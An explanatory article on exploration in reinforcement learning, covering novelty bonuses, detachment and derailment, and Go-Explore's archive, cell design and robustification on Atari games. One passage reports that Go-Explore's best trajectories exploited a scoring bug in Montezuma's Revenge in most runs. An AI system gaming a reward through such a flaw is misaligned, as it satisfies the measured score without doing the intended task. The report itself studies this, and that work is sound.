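The lineage that led to the skull took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images. Each run that aimed for the skull tried 4.5 million and failed. The runs that succeeded in reproducing the crescent did so with larger networks, which had 26 connections on average, while the original had seven. Woolley and Stanley think that a search for resemblance matches one part of the picture at a time, adding a little structure for each part, and so never finds a simple rule, such as left-right symmetry, that would produce the whole.

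Woolley and Stanley tested whether the comparison of pixels was too crude. They gave the search the correct network layout for the simple pattern, so that it only had to find the connection strengths. It then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 353 generations on average. They argue that a stricter comparison would have made the harder images even more difficult to find, because it would penalise the stepping stones more heavily. For the eye, these include roughly the first seven of its 12 generations.

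However, the choice of targets put the direct search at a disadvantage. Woolley and Stanley chose images that people had already found on Picbreeder, a site with thousands of images, and its visitors had never needed to reach a skull in particular. People who arrive with a specific picture in mind often find the site frustrating, and Woolley and Stanley describe breeding the skull again from scratch as virtually impossible even for a person. They reply that nature never evolved the same organism twice either, and that an algorithm can be valuable for producing interesting things in general. That standard is reasonable for a website of pictures, but not for a task with a fixed goal, such as getting a robot to a particular exit.

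Woolley and Stanley did not try an automatic search for variety on the same targets. *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* came closer to that test by using MAP-Elites to evolve a target image. MAP-Elites compares resemblance to the target only between pictures of the same kind, so a picture that looks nothing like the target can survive if it is unlike the others. The stored variety helped the search avoid settling too early on a poor match. This suggests that much of the trouble in Woolley and Stanley's experiment came from discarding every picture that did not yet resemble the target, and that a search can still have a target if it stops discarding those pictures.

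## Why do novelty bonuses in reinforcement learning lose track of places worth exploring?

Novelty search drops the task's reward altogether. Reinforcement learning researchers usually keep it and add a second reward for novelty. At each step, the agent receives

r = rₑ + β rᵢ

where rₑ is the reward from the task, rᵢ is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state, and β sets the weight of the bonus. When the first points in a game are hundreds of steps away, the bonus is all the agent has to learn from at the start. Such bonuses raised scores on some very hard Atari games, but the developers of Go-Explore argue that agents trained on them tend to abandon promising places and then fail to get back.

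### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited a state. A common choice is 1/√n, which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The square root is used because the error in an average of n noisy observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates of what its actions lead to are least reliable.

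Counting works only if the agent sees the same states again. In an Atari game, a screen rarely repeats exactly, so almost every screen would count as new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. With ordinary counting, one more visit would raise a state's share of all visits from N/n to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for the N that would produce the same change gives the pseudo-count:

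N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.02. If learning from the screen raises the probability to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2 and the bonus is about 0.71. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. A small rise means the model had little left to learn about the screen, so the screen counts as familiar. A screen the agent has never seen can also count as familiar if it resembles earlier ones.

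Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects keys and opens doors in a maze of trap-filled rooms. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

### Predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured familiarity without a probability model by using two neural networks. The *target* network has random connection strengths that never change, so it always turns a given screen into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The *predictor* network learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent encounters. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is small for screens similar to those the predictor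 has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

Burda and colleagues first checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. The method also avoids most of the trouble that random events cause for other prediction-based bonuses, because the target's output depends only on the screen.

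On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames. The same learning algorithm without it averaged 2,497, and an average human player scores 4,753. One run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. An agent that received only the bonus, not the game's points, found 21 rooms. On Pitfall, however, the agents found no treasure.

Burda and colleagues also described a limit of their method. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them would earn points immediately. The agent seldom did this. They concluded that the bonus was enough to explore the consequences of short-term decisions, but not for long-term plans.

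### A state instead of a whole behaviour

Novelty search scores each attempt as a whole, whereas a novelty bonus scores each state the agent visits. The bonus therefore gives the agent feedback at every step, which is a considerable advantage when attempts are long.

A visit count or predictor network records how familiar a state is, but not how to reach it. Only the policy network stores the route, and training keeps changing that network. Each visit also lowers the bonus along the whole route, including the parts the agent must cross again to reach new states.

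Novelty search has a milder version of this problem. Its archive stores descriptions of behaviour but not the networks that produced them, so the population can also drift away from a place it once reached. But the algorithm breeds directly from the networks that got closest to unexplored areas, and different members of the population can explore different places at once, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually has to fit everything it learns into one network.

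### Detachment

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term *detachment* for losing track of a promising area before the agent has explored it. They illustrate it with an agent that starts every attempt between two mazes, neither of which it has visited:

1. The agent happens to enter the west maze. The bonus trains it to get about halfway through.
2. Random variation in its actions then takes it into the east maze, where every state still pays the full bonus. It explores the whole of that maze.
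3. Meanwhile, training on the east maze overwrites what the network had learned about the west. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, a common problem in neural networks.
4. The agent has nothing left to explore in the east and has no incentive to go west, because it has already used up the bonus on the first half of that maze.

Unvisited states in the west maze still give the full bonus, but the states leading to them no longer do. If the agent has walked a 50-step path there 10,000 times, each state on the path now gives a bonus of 0.01, while the first state beyond it gives 1. The agent would gain from walking the path again if it remembered how, but once it has forgotten, it has to find 50 correct steps with almost no guidance, which is the sparse-reward problem the bonus was supposed to solve. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022)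 similarly attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with catastrophic forgetting, and notes that intrinsic rewards can be sparse too.

Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience on which the network continues to train, could in theory prevent detachment. But the buffer would have to be large enough to keep data about the west maze until the agent needed it, and very large buffers can make training unstable.

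Another remedy is to let the bonus grow back between visits. Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990 had a bonus that increased with the time since the last visit, according to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022). Ecoffet and colleagues object that an agent with such a bonus could go back and forth between the mazes forever. The worry is reasonable, but they offer no experiment to support it, and the agent might get a little further into the west maze each time.

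### Derailment

An agent that remembers the way to a promising state may still fail to return there, because its exploratory actions can disrupt its return. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *derailment*. The bonus only rewards the agent for going back to such states, and the agent depends on some randomness in its actions to discover them. In the common *epsilon-greedy* method, it picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates best. The same randomness applies both on the way to the promising state and after arrival.

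Suppose a path takes 100 exact steps and each step carries a 5% chance of a disrupting action. The agent completes the path with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about once in 170 attempts. For a path of 200 steps, the figure is about once in 28,500. Lowering the randomness helps the agent to arrive but leaves it with little exploration once it is there:

| Chance of an exploratory action at each step | Chance of completing the 100 steps | Average number of exploratory actions in the next 100 steps |
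|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 1% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1 |

No constant exploration rate works well for both following a known path and exploring beyond it. If getting past the end of a 100-action path takes five exploratory actions in a row, the best rate is 5 in 105, or about 4.8%. At that rate, the agent completes the path and then takes five exploratory actions only about once in 540 million attempts, and those five may still be the wrong ones. An agent that followed the path exactly and began to explore only at the end could try five new actions on every attempt.

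These figures assume that any exploratory action on the way ruins the attempt. This is roughly true on a narrow ledge, where a wrong step is fatal, but on open ground the agent can step back. Derailment should therefore matter most in tasks that require long, precise sequences of actions.

Many algorithms start with a lot of randomness and reduce it during training, which is known as *annealing*. But if reaching a distant state requires precise actions, the agent can't get there reliably until the randomness is low, and by then it hardly explores once it arrives.

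Other algorithms choose actions at random, using probabilities set by a policy. Ideally, the policy would be nearly certain of its actions in familiar places and uncertain in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that neural networks can't be relied on to do this, because they are often overconfident about inputs unlike anything in their training. Developers therefore add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probabilities more evenly. The bonus applies equally at every step of the trajectory, so a large one disrupts the agent's return to a promising place and a small one leaves too little exploration once it arrives.

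The agent needs to act with little randomness on the way to a place worth exploring and with a lot once it arrives. Go-Explore is one method that does this. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another, LEAF (Latent Exploration Along the Frontier), which goes to the edge of the known states without random actions and explores randomly from there.

### Does the evidence support the diagnosis?

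Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment and derailment as hypotheses about why bonus methods fail. The two-maze story is a thought experiment, but they offer some direct evidence of derailment from a simulated robot arm that discovered how to grasp an object but rarely repeated it.

Later comparisons cast doubt on how much the bonuses had achieved. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, gave several bonuses to the same learning agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. They used *sticky actions*, an Atari test rule that makes the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time. On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation did no better than the older pseudo-counts. Each averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than epsilon-greedy exploration alone.

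On six other hard-exploration games, the bonuses gave no visible advantage over epsilon-greedy exploration, and on Gravitar they did significantly worse. Across 60 games, they helped on a few games and hurt by about as much on others. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from better learning algorithms and longer training. They also suggest that a bonus may be partly redundant with Rainbow, which already trains more often on rare but informative experiences.

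When they extended training to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off, and some fell. Only random network distillation continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge. They note that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress. Detachment would produce this pattern, since the agent uses up the bonus nearby and can't get back to what remains elsewhere. Their settings, which they had tuned for the shorter training, might also produce it. Derailment is less likely here than in the 5% example, because their agents' rate of random actions fell to 1% within the first million frames. At that rate, the agents are more likely to explore too little after arriving. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

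*Episodic* bonuses come closer to testing detachment. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) starts with the same criticism that Ecoffet and colleagues make, that once a state is no longer new, the agent has no incentive to return to it, whatever lies beyond. Its agent keeps a memory of the states in the current attempt, or episode, and empties it before the next one. The bonus is high if a state differs from its nearest neighbours in that memory. An agent between the two mazes would receive the bonus again on every attempt for walking the familiar path west. A second factor, based on random network distillation, multiplies the bonus by up to five for states that are new over all of training.

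In the hard-exploration Atari games, the agent scored about twice as much as the one it was built on. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, where earlier methods had needed human demonstrations or hand-crafted features to score at all. However, it played without sticky actions, which made the game easier. We would expect this improvement if vanishing bonuses had been holding agents back. But Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained policies with different values of β, so the bonus may not explain all of the improvement. An episodic bonus also does not prevent random actions from disrupting the agent's way back to a place worth exploring.

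*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two later novelty bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B rewards the agent for reaching screens whose features differ from those seen earlier in the episode, which in simple navigation tasks is close to counting visits to each position. NovelD rewards the agent for moving from a more familiar state to a less familiar one, and only on the first visit in an episode, so the bonus is concentrated at the edge of the known area. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the random-network bonus more consistent by having the predictor learn from random samples instead of one fixed output. However, a more accurate measure of novelty doesn't help an agent remember the way to an abandoned area.

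Detachment and derailment also can't be the whole explanation, because a bonus can favour poor exploration even when neither occurs. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a colourful display, and skipping the inspection to keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours that follow a known rule, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about the machine.

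Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that earns the largest possible count-based bonus skips the inspection, because the display provides more variety. Two bonuses for surprising observations also favour skipping it. Viteri and colleagues built the environment to expose this fault, and they also identify conditions under which intrinsic rewards lead to the best exploration. We can't tell from this result how often the fault matters in practice, but it does show that remembering places better and returning to them more reliably can't fix every bonus.

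Work on language models suggests that the novelty bonus and the task's reward also interfere with each other when they train the same policy. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward for correct answers made results worse, while giving the bonus to separate explorer models worked better. On five sets of mathematics problems, this method averaged 48.9% with random network distillation, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training and 47.3% for ordinary training with four times as many steps. A version closer to novelty search, which compared each correct solution with its 16 nearest neighbours among recent ones, averaged 47.4%. The advantage over longer training is small, and a language model solving a mathematics problem doesn't have to return to places it has already visited, as an agent exploring a maze does. But the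 result supports the broader idea that exploring and performing well are easier to learn separately.

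## How does Go-Explore remember, return and then explore?

Go-Explore still uses novelty as a guide, but it no longer gives the agent a reward bonus for finding it. To avoid detachment and derailment, it keeps an archive of how to reach each place it has found, and returns to one of those places before exploring further. In the version that Ecoffet and colleagues tested on the most games, it returns by loading a saved simulator state, much as a player loads a saved game.

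In this version, the exploration phase needs no neural network. It produces a list of actions that scores well, and a second phase, robustification, uses such lists to train a policy.

### The loop

The archive has one entry for each *cell*, a group of similar states that the algorithm treats as one place. In the 2019 version, Ecoffet and colleagues stored four things in each entry:

- the trajectory that led from the start of the game to the cell
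- a saved copy of the simulator at the moment the agent arrived
- the score the agent had collected by then
- the length of the trajectory

The algorithm also keeps counts for each cell, such as how often exploration has passed through it. In words, the procedure is:

1. Put the starting state in the archive, with an empty trajectory.
2. Select a cell at random, giving rarely visited cells a higher chance.
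3. Return to it by loading its saved copy of the simulator.
4. Explore by taking 100 random steps, or fewer if the game ends first.
5. Work out which cell the agent is in after each step.
6. If the archive has no entry for that cell, add one. If it has one, replace it when the new trajectory has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.
7. Update the counts and go back to step 2, until the budget of game frames runs out.

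One short burst of exploration can change several entries in the archive. Suppose the algorithm selects a cell that took 200 steps to reach, with a score of 100. After 40 random steps, the agent enters an unknown cell, which the algorithm adds to the archive with a trajectory of 240 steps. After 70 steps, the agent enters a known cell whose stored trajectory has the same score but took 300 steps. The new trajectory took 270, so it replaces the old one. After 90 steps, the agent enters a cell whose stored trajectory has a higher score, 400, so that entry stays as it is.

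Loading a saved state also reduces computing time. Without added randomness, an Atari game always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the agent could also return by replaying the stored actions from the start. In the 2019 runs with the best cells, finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge took 58 million frames on average, but would have taken about 1.5 billion with replays. On Pitfall, replays would have lengthened whole runs from 4 billion frames to about a trillion.

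### What saving progress buys

In the earlier task with 18 actions and ten exact steps, saving progress cut the average number of attempts from 3.6 trillion to about 180. Go-Explore would match that lower average if each correct action reached a new cell and the algorithm always selected the newest cell next.

The saving depends mostly on the first condition. If the cells are coarser, the agent has to get several actions right before it reaches the next cell, and it loses everything short of that:

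| Correct actions needed to reach the next cell | Cells to discover | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 180 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,620 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 trillion |

The second condition matters less here. If Go-Explore picked among its stored cells with equal probability, it would waste many attempts on old ones but still finish after about 990 attempts (18 × (1 + 2 + … + 10)). In a world with many branches, old cells far outnumber promising ones, so the choice of cell matters more.

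Because the saving depends so much on the cells, Go-Explore needs a good rule for deciding which states belong together.

### What counts as a new place

Ecoffet and colleagues trace the idea of keeping a list of known states back at least to E³, an algorithm Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. Kearns and Singh noted that it fails when there are too many states to list. Since Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, Go-Explore ignores most of their detail.

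In 2019, Go-Explore turned each frame grey, shrank it to 11 by 8 blocks and rounded each block's brightness to one of eight shades. Frames that produced the same shrunken image belonged to the same cell. Each block covered about 15 by 26 pixels of the original frame, so small movements often left the image unchanged, while walking across the room usually changed it. The method used no knowledge of the game, although Ecoffet and colleagues chose the image size and number of shades by trying many combinations.

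Cells that are too coarse hide progress, as in the bottom rows of the table above. In the extreme case, every frame falls into one cell and the search never stores anything new. If cells are too fine, a flickering torch can be enough to create a new one, and the archive fills up with copies of the same place. Each copy has a low visit count, so the search keeps returning to them as if they were unexplored.

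Pitfall showed both problems. With the settings from Montezuma's Revenge, the search found about 22 of the game's 255 rooms and then almost no new cells. With 16 shades instead of eight, it found up to 30 rooms and was still finding more when it reached 50 gigabytes and ran out of memory. Neither version found any treasure. Pitfall also has places that look almost the same but require different actions, and a finer image of the current screen can't fully solve this problem.

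According to *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022), slightly changing the cells changes the results on Montezuma's Revenge by a factor of ten. Even in a simple maze, the width of the cells and the placement of the grid greatly affected how much of the maze the agent covered in 100,000 steps.

### Tuning the cells during the search

For the 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues let the program choose the width, height and number of shades itself. It keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and regularly tries out new settings on them. For each setting, it calculates

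O = H / L

and keeps the setting with the highest O. The two parts are

H = −(Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the sample produces, pᵢ is the share of frames in cell i, and T is a target number of cells. H is the *normalised entropy*, which measures how evenly the frames are spread. It is 1 if every cell contains the same number of frames and approaches 0 if nearly all frames are in one cell. L is a penalty for missing the target and equals 1 when n equals T.

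With a target of 100 cells, four possible settings would score as follows:

| Cells produced | Spread of the frames | H | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | even | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | even | 1 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 90% in one cell, the rest even | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

The last setting produces exactly the target number of cells but scores worst, because it puts most observations in one cell, so the search would treat them as the same place. The penalty grows without limit as the number of cells rises above the target, but with too few cells it never exceeds √2, its value at twice the target number.

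When the settings change, the program converts the whole archive to the new cells, which can merge old entries. If more than 50,000 entries remain, it runs one more cycle of exploration and tunes the cells again.

With tuned cells, Go-Explore found treasure in Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues had changed the selection rule too, so the tuning may not fully explain the result. The formula also doesn't separate differences that matter from those that don't. A background that changes colour could spread the frames over many cells as evenly as a long corridor does, without giving the agent anywhere new to go.

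### Cells built on knowledge of the game

An experimenter who knows which features of a game matter can build the cells from those instead. Ecoffet and colleagues call this using *domain knowledge*. Their cells for Montezuma's Revenge consist of the level, the room, the agent's position on a coarse grid, the keys it holds and the rooms where it found them. Their cells for Pitfall consist of only the room and the position.

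Small hand-written programs read these facts from the screen. In both games, for example, they can find the character by looking for pixels with a particular amount of red, and they detect a change of room when the character jumps from one edge of the screen to the other. For a simulated robot arm that puts an object on a shelf, the cells record which half-metre cube the gripper is in, whether it touches or grips the object, and whether the object is on the right shelf. If the shelf has a door, the cells also record the positions of the door and its latch.

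Such cells leave out moving enemies and can separate rooms that look alike. The search found all 255 rooms of Pitfall with them. But the experimenter must know in advance which facts matter, just as novelty search requires a suitable behaviour description. Later researchers have tried training a model to learn the cells.

### Choosing where to start

In the basic 2021 version, the chance of selecting a cell is proportional to its weight,

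W = 1/√(C_seen + 1)

where C_seen is the number of bursts of exploration that have passed through the cell. Several visits during one burst count once. Take an archive of three cells with counts of 0, 3 and 99. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6, so Go-Explore selects them with probabilities of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625.

This preference is fairly mild. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) lists three versions of Go-Explore. One selects cells uniformly, another in proportion to 1/visits^α, and the third by task-specific rules. The square root corresponds to α = ½. With α = 1, the same three cells would have probabilities of about 79%, 20% and 1%.

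No cell ever has a weight of zero. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the archive to a map on which the roads are unknown. A route-planning algorithm can cross off a junction once it has tried every road from it, but Go-Explore's random actions may always have missed an exit. Still, a low weight can cut an area off in practice, even though it remains in the archive. In the maze tests of *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, the selection rule sometimes dropped a frequently visited cell before the agent had found the next one.

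The 2019 rule had more parts. It could combine how often the agent had seen a cell with how often the algorithm had selected it, both in total and since the cell last led to a discovery. With domain knowledge on Montezuma's Revenge, the best settings used none of these counts. They favoured cells with missing neighbours on the grid and, much more strongly, cells where the archive had no entry at the same position with more keys.

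For the same game in 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues added a bonus to the basic weight for missing horizontal neighbours and for holding the most keys at a position. They then multiplied the sum by 0.1 for each level the cell was behind the furthest level reached. Taking neighbours into account helped a lot on Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect on Pitfall.

A large archive can also make a promising cell unlikely to be selected. Suppose 10,000 cells have each been seen 99 times, and one new cell has been seen once. The old cells have a combined weight of 1,000 and the new one a weight of 0.71, so Go-Explore selects the new cell about once in 1,400 draws. The program draws 100 cells at a time and explores from them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't change the odds on each draw.

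Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, proved a general version of this for the 2019 rule. The chance that the next attempt enters a particular unexplored chamber has an upper limit inversely proportional to the size of the archive. To counter this, *TopoExplore* uses the shape of the explored area. When stored cells surround a region that the agent has never entered, they share a selection bonus that grows with the archive. A cell loses its share if repeated attempts from it fail.

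This method found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. In worlds where both found it, this method took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. Many of these worlds contain closed chambers, which suit the method. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely surrounds a room before entering it, and the bonus did not improve the score. Exploration based on visit counts can evidently be improved, but how much depends on the layout of the world.

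### Exploring with random actions

After returning to a cell, the agent takes 100 random steps, just under seven seconds of play. At each step it repeats its previous action with 95% probability and otherwise picks one of the available actions at random, so it picks an action only about six times in the 100 steps. The robot arm takes 30 steps and repeats its previous action with 90% probability.

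Repeating actions helps the agent cover ground. For example, it might need to hold the joystick to the right for 20 steps to cross a room. If it picked randomly among 18 actions at each step, the chance of doing this would be 1 in 18²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁵. With the 95% rule, the chance is about 1 in 45. But the rule makes precise timing harder, because the chance of switching to a particular action at a given step falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 360. Saving progress partly makes up for this, because the agent can start many bursts from just before a difficult jump.

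Ecoffet and colleagues find it remarkable that such crude exploration works, and conclude that remembering good places and returning to them is the key. Their robot arm experiment gives some support for this. They trained a policy with the 1/√n bonus on the same cells, so both methods used nearly the same formula, but Go-Explore used it to decide where to start and the bonus method used it as a reward. The bonus method found only a fraction of the cells, even after 50 times as many frames. However, it also had to learn to control the arm and could not load saved states, so the experiment tests Go-Explore as a whole rather than any single part of it.

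### Where reward enters

Go-Explore's basic selection weight is based on novelty alone and ignores the game's score, so a cell with 10,000 points is no more likely to be the next starting place than an equally visited cell with none. Go-Explore does use the score when the agent enters a known cell, replacing the stored trajectory if the new one scores higher.

The replacement rule has a large effect over a long run. On Pitfall with domain knowledge, the search stopped finding new rooms and cells after about 2 billion frames, but the best score kept rising for about another billion as the search mostly replaced poor trajectories with better ones to the same places. It eventually got stuck below the maximum score because its short random bursts could not improve any stored trajectory, which shows that the replacement rule can itself get stuck in local optima.

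Go-Explore can also favor trajectories that exploit a bug. In Montezuma's Revenge, a certain sequence of actions traps the player in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. In 2019, the highest-scoring trajectory used this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level without domain knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out these trajectories before training a policy.

A replacement improves only one entry. If the agent finds a better way to cell B, the entry for cell C, which it first reached through B, keeps its old trajectory. By the new route, the agent may arrive at B in a slightly different state, from which the old actions would no longer lead to C. The 2019 version reset the count of how often B had been selected, in case the new state was a better stepping stone, so a higher score could indirectly make a cell more likely to be selected.

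Replacing a state with a higher-scoring one can also be a mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, opening a door earns points but uses up a key. If two states look alike and fall into the same cell, the archive keeps the one with more points and discards the one that still has the key. Including keys in the cell representation avoids this by giving the two states separate entries. With domain knowledge, the selection rule for this game also favours the highest level reached. The level measures progress towards finishing the game, though it isn't a score, so this version doesn't rely on novelty alone even when selecting cells.

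Other researchers have used reward differently. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) makes the reward collected so far part of the cell, so the same scene with a different score counts as a new cell. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) uses a learned representation that doesn't allow entries to replace each other, and adds the score to the selection weight instead. This gives reward a more direct influence, because the search returns more often to places with high scores.

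### Compared with novelty search and MAP-Elites

Ecoffet and colleagues describe Go-Explore as an enhanced version of MAP-Elites, which sorts policies by their behaviour and keeps the best one of each kind. The three methods differ mainly in what they store and what they change:

| | Novelty search | MAP-Elites | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive entry | Description of a past behaviour | Best policy for one kind of behaviour | Best trajectory to a cell, with a saved state |
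| What can be new | A whole attempt | A whole attempt | Any state during an attempt |
| Test of novelty | Average distance to the nearest neighbours | No policy of that kind yet | No entry for that cell yet |
| Next attempt | A changed network, from the start | A changed policy, from the start | Random actions, from the saved state |
| Role of reward | Only to check for success | Decides which policy to keep | Decides which trajectory to keep |

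In the corridor example, novelty search had recorded robots stopping at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and it scored newcomers at 1.5, 6 and 11 as 0.5, 4 and 5. With cells one unit wide, Go-Explore would count 1.5 as known and both 6 and 11 as equally new. This test is quick because the program only looks up one cell instead of measuring distances to many neighbours, but it discards information about how unusual a place is.

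The methods would also treat a goal at 1.6 differently. In novelty search, stopping there would earn almost no novelty. In Go-Explore, the goal's cell is already in the archive, but if reaching the goal earns points, the successful trajectory replaces the one stored there.

The largest practical difference is that Go-Explore builds on a discovery by keeping the stored route and adding to it. Novelty search and MAP-Elites instead change a policy and run it again from the start, and the change may spoil the early part of the route as well as the end. However, these two methods produce policies that can react to what the agent observes. Go-Explore's exploration phase produces a fixed list of actions, which is only sure to work if the game responds exactly as it did before.

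## How does Go-Explore cope when the world is random or cannot be reset?

Ecoffet and colleagues designed *robustification* to turn the exploration phase's fixed lists of actions into a policy that can react to what happens. They also built a version of Go-Explore that trains a policy during exploration and never loads a saved state.

### Why a stored trajectory is brittle

Sticky actions make no difference while the agent holds down the same button, but they delay a switch to another button 25% of the time. If a stored trajectory contains 50 switches, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. Some delays are harmless, but a late jump can leave the character a few pixels from its recorded position, with the enemies in different places, and the agent still replays the remaining actions unchanged.

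Loading saved states adds to the problem, because the agent only has to get past each obstacle once. Someone who saves a video game after every lucky escape can finish a level without being able to reliably beat it. Similarly, the archive stores a route that worked once but no estimate of how often it would work again.

### Learning a trajectory backwards

For robustification, Ecoffet and colleagues used the *backward algorithm*, the method that Salimans and Chen had tried on the blind cliff walk. With a human demonstration of an Atari game, it works as follows:

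1. Load a state from near the end of the demonstration.
2. Let the policy play on from there, and train it on the game's own reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Count an attempt as a success if it earns at least as much as the demonstration did from that point.
4. Once at least 20% of attempts succeed, move the starting point a little earlier.
5. Repeat until the policy starts at the beginning of the game.

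In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent first starts a single jump away from the first key. Later it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of a skull it has to jump over, then on a rope. Each time, it has already learned most of what comes next, so it only has to discover one short new piece. Salimans and Chen found it crucial to move the starting point according to the agent's success. A schedule fixed in advance did not give good results on difficult tasks.

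The policy learns from the game's score, so it doesn't have to copy the demonstration. Salimans and Chen recorded a game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their trained policy scored 74,500. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that they hadn't known reappears after a while.

But the policy was still fairly brittle. Although its own choices varied slightly during training, the game was predictable. With sticky actions, the policy's average score fell to 10,000. Salimans and Chen also found no settings that worked for all of Gravitar or Pitfall. Training on Montezuma's Revenge took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not check how consistent the result was.

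Like the exploration phase, the backward algorithm needs a simulator that can load states from the middle of a game, but the finished policy doesn't. Robustification therefore suits a robot that trains in a realistic enough simulation and is then used outside it, but not one that has to learn entirely in the real world.

### What Go-Explore changed

Ecoffet and colleagues trained their Atari policies with sticky actions from the start of robustification, so the policies had to learn to recover from delays. They allowed an attempt to fall up to 50 frames behind the demonstration before it counted as a failure.

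Go-Explore also used ten demonstrations instead of one. Human demonstrations are hard to collect, but Go-Explore can produce another by rerunning its exploration phase. Each attempt started from a point in a randomly chosen demonstration, or occasionally from the normal beginning of the game. Starting from the beginning sometimes produced a policy with a superhuman score before the backward algorithm had reached the start of any demonstration.

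Another addition was *self-imitation learning*. A few of the parallel training processes replayed the demonstrations instead of playing the game. The policy learned to repeat each recorded action with a weight of

max(0, R − V)

where R is the reward that the demonstration went on to collect, with later rewards counting for less, and V is the amount the network currently expects from that state. If the demonstration collected 500 and the network expects 300, the weight is 200. If the network expects 600, the weight is zero. The demonstration therefore stops influencing the policy's actions wherever the policy expects to do better.

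The last major change was to how rewards were scaled. Many Atari agents treat every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so in Pitfall losing a few points would count as much as finding treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues instead used the demonstrations to estimate the size of each game's rewards, then scaled them to a similar range across games.

With these changes, the algorithm produced working policies for both Gravitar and Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues made all the changes at once and used different demonstrations than Salimans and Chen did, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Robustification also took 10 billion frames on most games, compared with 2 billion for the exploration that produced the demonstrations. Ecoffet and colleagues ran exploration on 55 Atari games but robustification on only 11.

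The ten demonstrations for the simulated robot arm all came from a single exploration run and were chosen to share as little of their history as possible. In some, the arm threw the object onto the shelf, while in others it put the object down gently. Of 200 robustification runs, 198 produced a policy that succeeded more than 98.5% of the time.

### Why a policy can outscore its demonstrations

In seven of the 11 Atari games, the final policies scored higher on average than the trajectories from the exploration phase, even though only the policies had to cope with sticky actions. On Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, the average score rose from 24,758 to 43,791. Ecoffet and colleagues say this is because reinforcement learning is better than short bursts of random actions at making the small adjustments that collect a few more points, and because a policy trained on ten demonstrations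 can follow the best one while still learning from the others.

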